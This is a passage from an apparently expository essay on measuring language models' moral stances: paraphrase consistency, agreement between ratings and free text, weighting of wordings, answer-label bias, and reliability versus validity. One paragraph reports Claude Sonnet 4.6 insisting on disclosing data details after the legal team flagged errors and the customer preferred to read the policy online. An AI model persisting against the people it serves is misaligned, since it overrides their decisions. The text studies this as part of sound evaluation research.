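A more informative test is to change the facts and see whether the average moves in a sensible direction. Libert and colleagues did this with their five levels of stakes. They averaged the verdict rate over the paraphrases at each level, then divided the net change from the first level to the last by the total movement along the way. If the averages were 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, the net change would be 0.6 and the total movement 0.8, giving a score of 0.75 before a correction for sampling noise. A score of 1 means the rate never reversed direction.

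Of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma, 22 scored at least 0.9. This is evidence for an underlying tendency, but a flat rate also scores 1, and many rates in the dilemma about a financial service's use of data were nearly flat. Libert and colleagues accept that the models show recognisable preferences but deny that a general tendency with this much variation around it amounts to a coherent policy.

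The answer may also differ between dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate moved by 99 points between two wordings elsewhere, but the model disclosed the data policy almost every time at every level of stakes. An average that close to 1 is possible only if the rate is high under every wording tested, so it is reasonable to conclude that this model has a common disposition across those wordings in this dilemma.

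Yet the same disposition made Claude slow to respond to new facts. In some runs, it insisted on disclosing the details even after the legal team told it that the internal documents contained errors and the customer asked to read the policy online. Across all runs of this dilemma where everyone involved preferred the same option, Claude chose that option only about 72% of the time.

Libert and colleagues conclude that if an underlying policy exists, developers can train a model to express it consistently across paraphrases. If none exists, they argue, training the model's outputs is insufficient in principle, and developers must rely on guardrails and restrictions on use. The second conclusion is doubtful because training changes how a model gets from a text to a verdict, so it could produce agreement between wordings even where no common disposition existed before.

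### Agreement between ratings and free text

Huang measured models' views of the same dilemmas by several methods, which gives better evidence of a disposition than more paraphrases would. For the numerical ratings, Huang subtracted one action's average acceptability from the other's, giving each dilemma a score between −1 and 1. Across equivalent forms of the question, this score had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. By comparison, the bias in yes/no questions reached 0.91 on a scale of the same length.

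Huang also compared the ratings with the models' free-text decisions, dilemma by dilemma, in 21 configurations, and found a median correlation of 0.87. The free-text decisions agreed equally well with yes/no answers after Huang averaged out the biases in those answers. Since each call was separate, the model could not have adjusted one answer to match another. Huang concludes that the agreement must come from a stable underlying disposition.

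Gemini 3 Flash's unusual answers support this. On a dilemma labelled "Rwanda", it scored +0.99 in favour of the sacrificial action, while the other models averaged −0.67. Gemini gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low meant acceptable, a pattern that a habit of picking large numbers could not produce. It also argued for the action before rating it, and chose the action again in free text. Huang checked only about 20 raw responses, on the three dilemmas where Gemini differed most, but they all support the same conclusion.

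The agreement rules out biases that affect only one method, such as a preference for the word "no", but not a bias that affects all of them. Every method used the same story text, so a phrase that made one option sound more attractive could have influenced the ratings, the free text and the yes/no answers alike. Huang says the results concern the form of the question, not changes in the content. They are therefore compatible with the large gaps found by Libert and colleagues, who changed the text of the stories.

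An experiment combining the two designs could test for such a bias. Researchers would write several versions of each story, collect ratings on one version and free-text decisions on another, and see whether the correlation stayed near 0.87. If it fell sharply, much of the agreement would have come from the shared text.

A correlation of 0.87 is also weak evidence about close cases. It means that the two methods rank the dilemmas similarly, but one could still produce stronger support for an action than the other on every dilemma. The variation between question forms matters more when a score is near zero. If scores are roughly normal, with a typical standard deviation of 0.14, about a quarter of question forms would reverse the sign of a score of 0.1, but almost none would reverse a score of 0.5. Huang's evidence for a stance is therefore much stronger on dilemmas where a model clearly favours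 one side. The models may also have seen these published dilemmas in training, which could make their answers more consistent than they would be on new cases.

### How the choice of weights changes the average

Even if a model has a disposition, the average over five wordings depends on how much each wording counts:

average rate = sum of (weight of a wording × verdict rate under that wording).

Scherrer and colleagues used equal weights, but they point out that realistic ones would require a model of how users ask questions.

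The same model behaviour can give different averages, depending on how the wordings are weighted. In Dana's dilemma, the rates for the five wordings were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which average 0.64 with equal weights. If 40% of users asked in the style of wording 1, 30% in the style of wording 2 and 10% in each of the other styles, the average would be 0.75. If 30% asked in the style of wording 4, 40% in the style of wording 5 and 10% in each of the others, it would be 0.51.

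A confidence interval assumes that the tested wordings are a random sample of the wordings of interest, so it does not include the uncertainty about whether they are. If they come from the wrong source, adding more of them only makes the estimate of the wrong average more precise. A company could sample its users' real questions to find suitable weights, but weighting can correct only for kinds of wording that the study included. If every tested version is a tidy paragraph, weighting cannot show how the model answers a hurried message that omits half the facts.

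### What an average of one half can hide

An average near 0.5 is the hardest to interpret, because it can come from an even split under every wording or from wordings that produce opposite verdicts. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found a similar problem with answer labels. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each with two options labelled A and B, and asked each dilemma 20 times with the labels one way round and 20 times with them swapped. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. It therefore chose each option 20 times, and its average was exactly 0.50.

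Won and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model's most common letter stays the same after the swap. It stayed the same on 11 of the 18 dilemmas for Opus, nine for Claude Sonnet 5 and all 18 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. If a model chose letters by coin toss, its most common letter would stay the same on about 34% of dilemmas, or six of the 18, so Sonnet's result is not clear evidence that it favors a particular letter.

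The habit also depended on how the researchers ran the model. For Opus, the share of dilemmas with a fixed letter was 61% through a subscription command-line tool, 39% through the direct interface, and 22% with reasoning turned on. Won and colleagues claim only that results from the command-line tool often reflected a preference for a letter, not that turning on reasoning reveals the model's true values.

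### The mean, the distribution and the worst case

Different summaries of the same rates answer different questions.

| Summary | Dana's dilemma | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.64 | How often will the model endorse reporting, over a stated mix of wordings? |
| Distribution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | Does the verdict depend on how someone asks? |
| Worst case | 0.3, if failing to report is the harm | How badly could the model do under one of the tested wordings? |

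The mean is enough for a developer who wants to know how many users will receive a given verdict, if the wordings are weighted to match those users. A mean close to 0 or 1 also limits how much individual wordings can differ from it. If the true average over all acceptable wordings is 0.95, at most 10% of those wordings can have a rate of 0.5 or lower. If the average is 0.64, up to 72% can.

The distribution of verdicts is the best evidence on whether the model has a stance, because it shows whether different wordings produce the same verdict. It can also reveal unfairness that a mean hides, such as when people who write in one style receive different advice from people who write in another. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva worry that a person's skill at presenting a case may decide the outcome.

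For an agent that monitors a chemical plant, the worst case may matter most, since one badly handled leak could outweigh many good decisions. But the researcher has to decide which verdict is worse, and in Dana's dilemma that is the moral question itself. The worst rate, like the gap between the highest and lowest rates, also becomes more extreme with more wordings and more sampling noise, so two models can be compared only if they received the same set of wordings. Sending the worst wording again and reporting only the new answers removes the bias caused by sampling noise.

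### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives similar results under different acceptable conditions, and valid if it measures what the researcher intends. The generalizability coefficient measures only reliability, so a bias that appears under every wording can raise the coefficient while making the scores less valid.

In the invented honesty survey with five wordings, the variance between models was 0.010 and the error variance was 0.0046, giving a coefficient of 0.68. Suppose some models also tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, under every wording, and this adds 0.010 to the variance between models. The coefficient rises to 0.020/0.0246, or 0.81, so the survey looks more reliable. But only 41% of the variance in the scores now reflects differences in how much the models favour honesty.

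A bias like this can also go unnoticed when models' grades agree with people's. In Kishore's simulation, the models' average grades were biased towards longer requests but still correlated with human grades at 0.88, well above the usual benchmark of 0.70. Kishore found the bias only by checking whether the gap between model and human grades grew with the length of the text.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, show that the problem can be large. They gave 56 models tests of personality and attitudes to risk. Some tests include reversed items, so that an anxious person would agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". A model that tends to agree with everything would agree with both. If it always answers 4 on a five-point scale, it looks anxious on the first kind of item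 and calm on the second. Reversing the scores on the second kind and averaging the two puts the model at the midpoint.

On the personality test, this kind of response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Tests with few or no reversed items appeared highly reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha (a standard measure of how well a test's items agree) of 0.85 to 0.96. But on balanced tests, the average correlation between items fell to about zero.

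Most of the 56 models were small open ones, and the ten proprietary models had about half as much bias on average (0.23 versus 0.48). The tests did not cover moral dilemmas. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether models lack stable dispositions or whether tests written for people fail to detect them, since an item such as "I like to go to parties" may mean little for a language model.

The same bias cannot explain Huang's results, because a general tendency towards high numbers or approval cancels out when one rating is subtracted from the other. A bias towards one course of action, such as one created by the wording of the story, would not cancel out.
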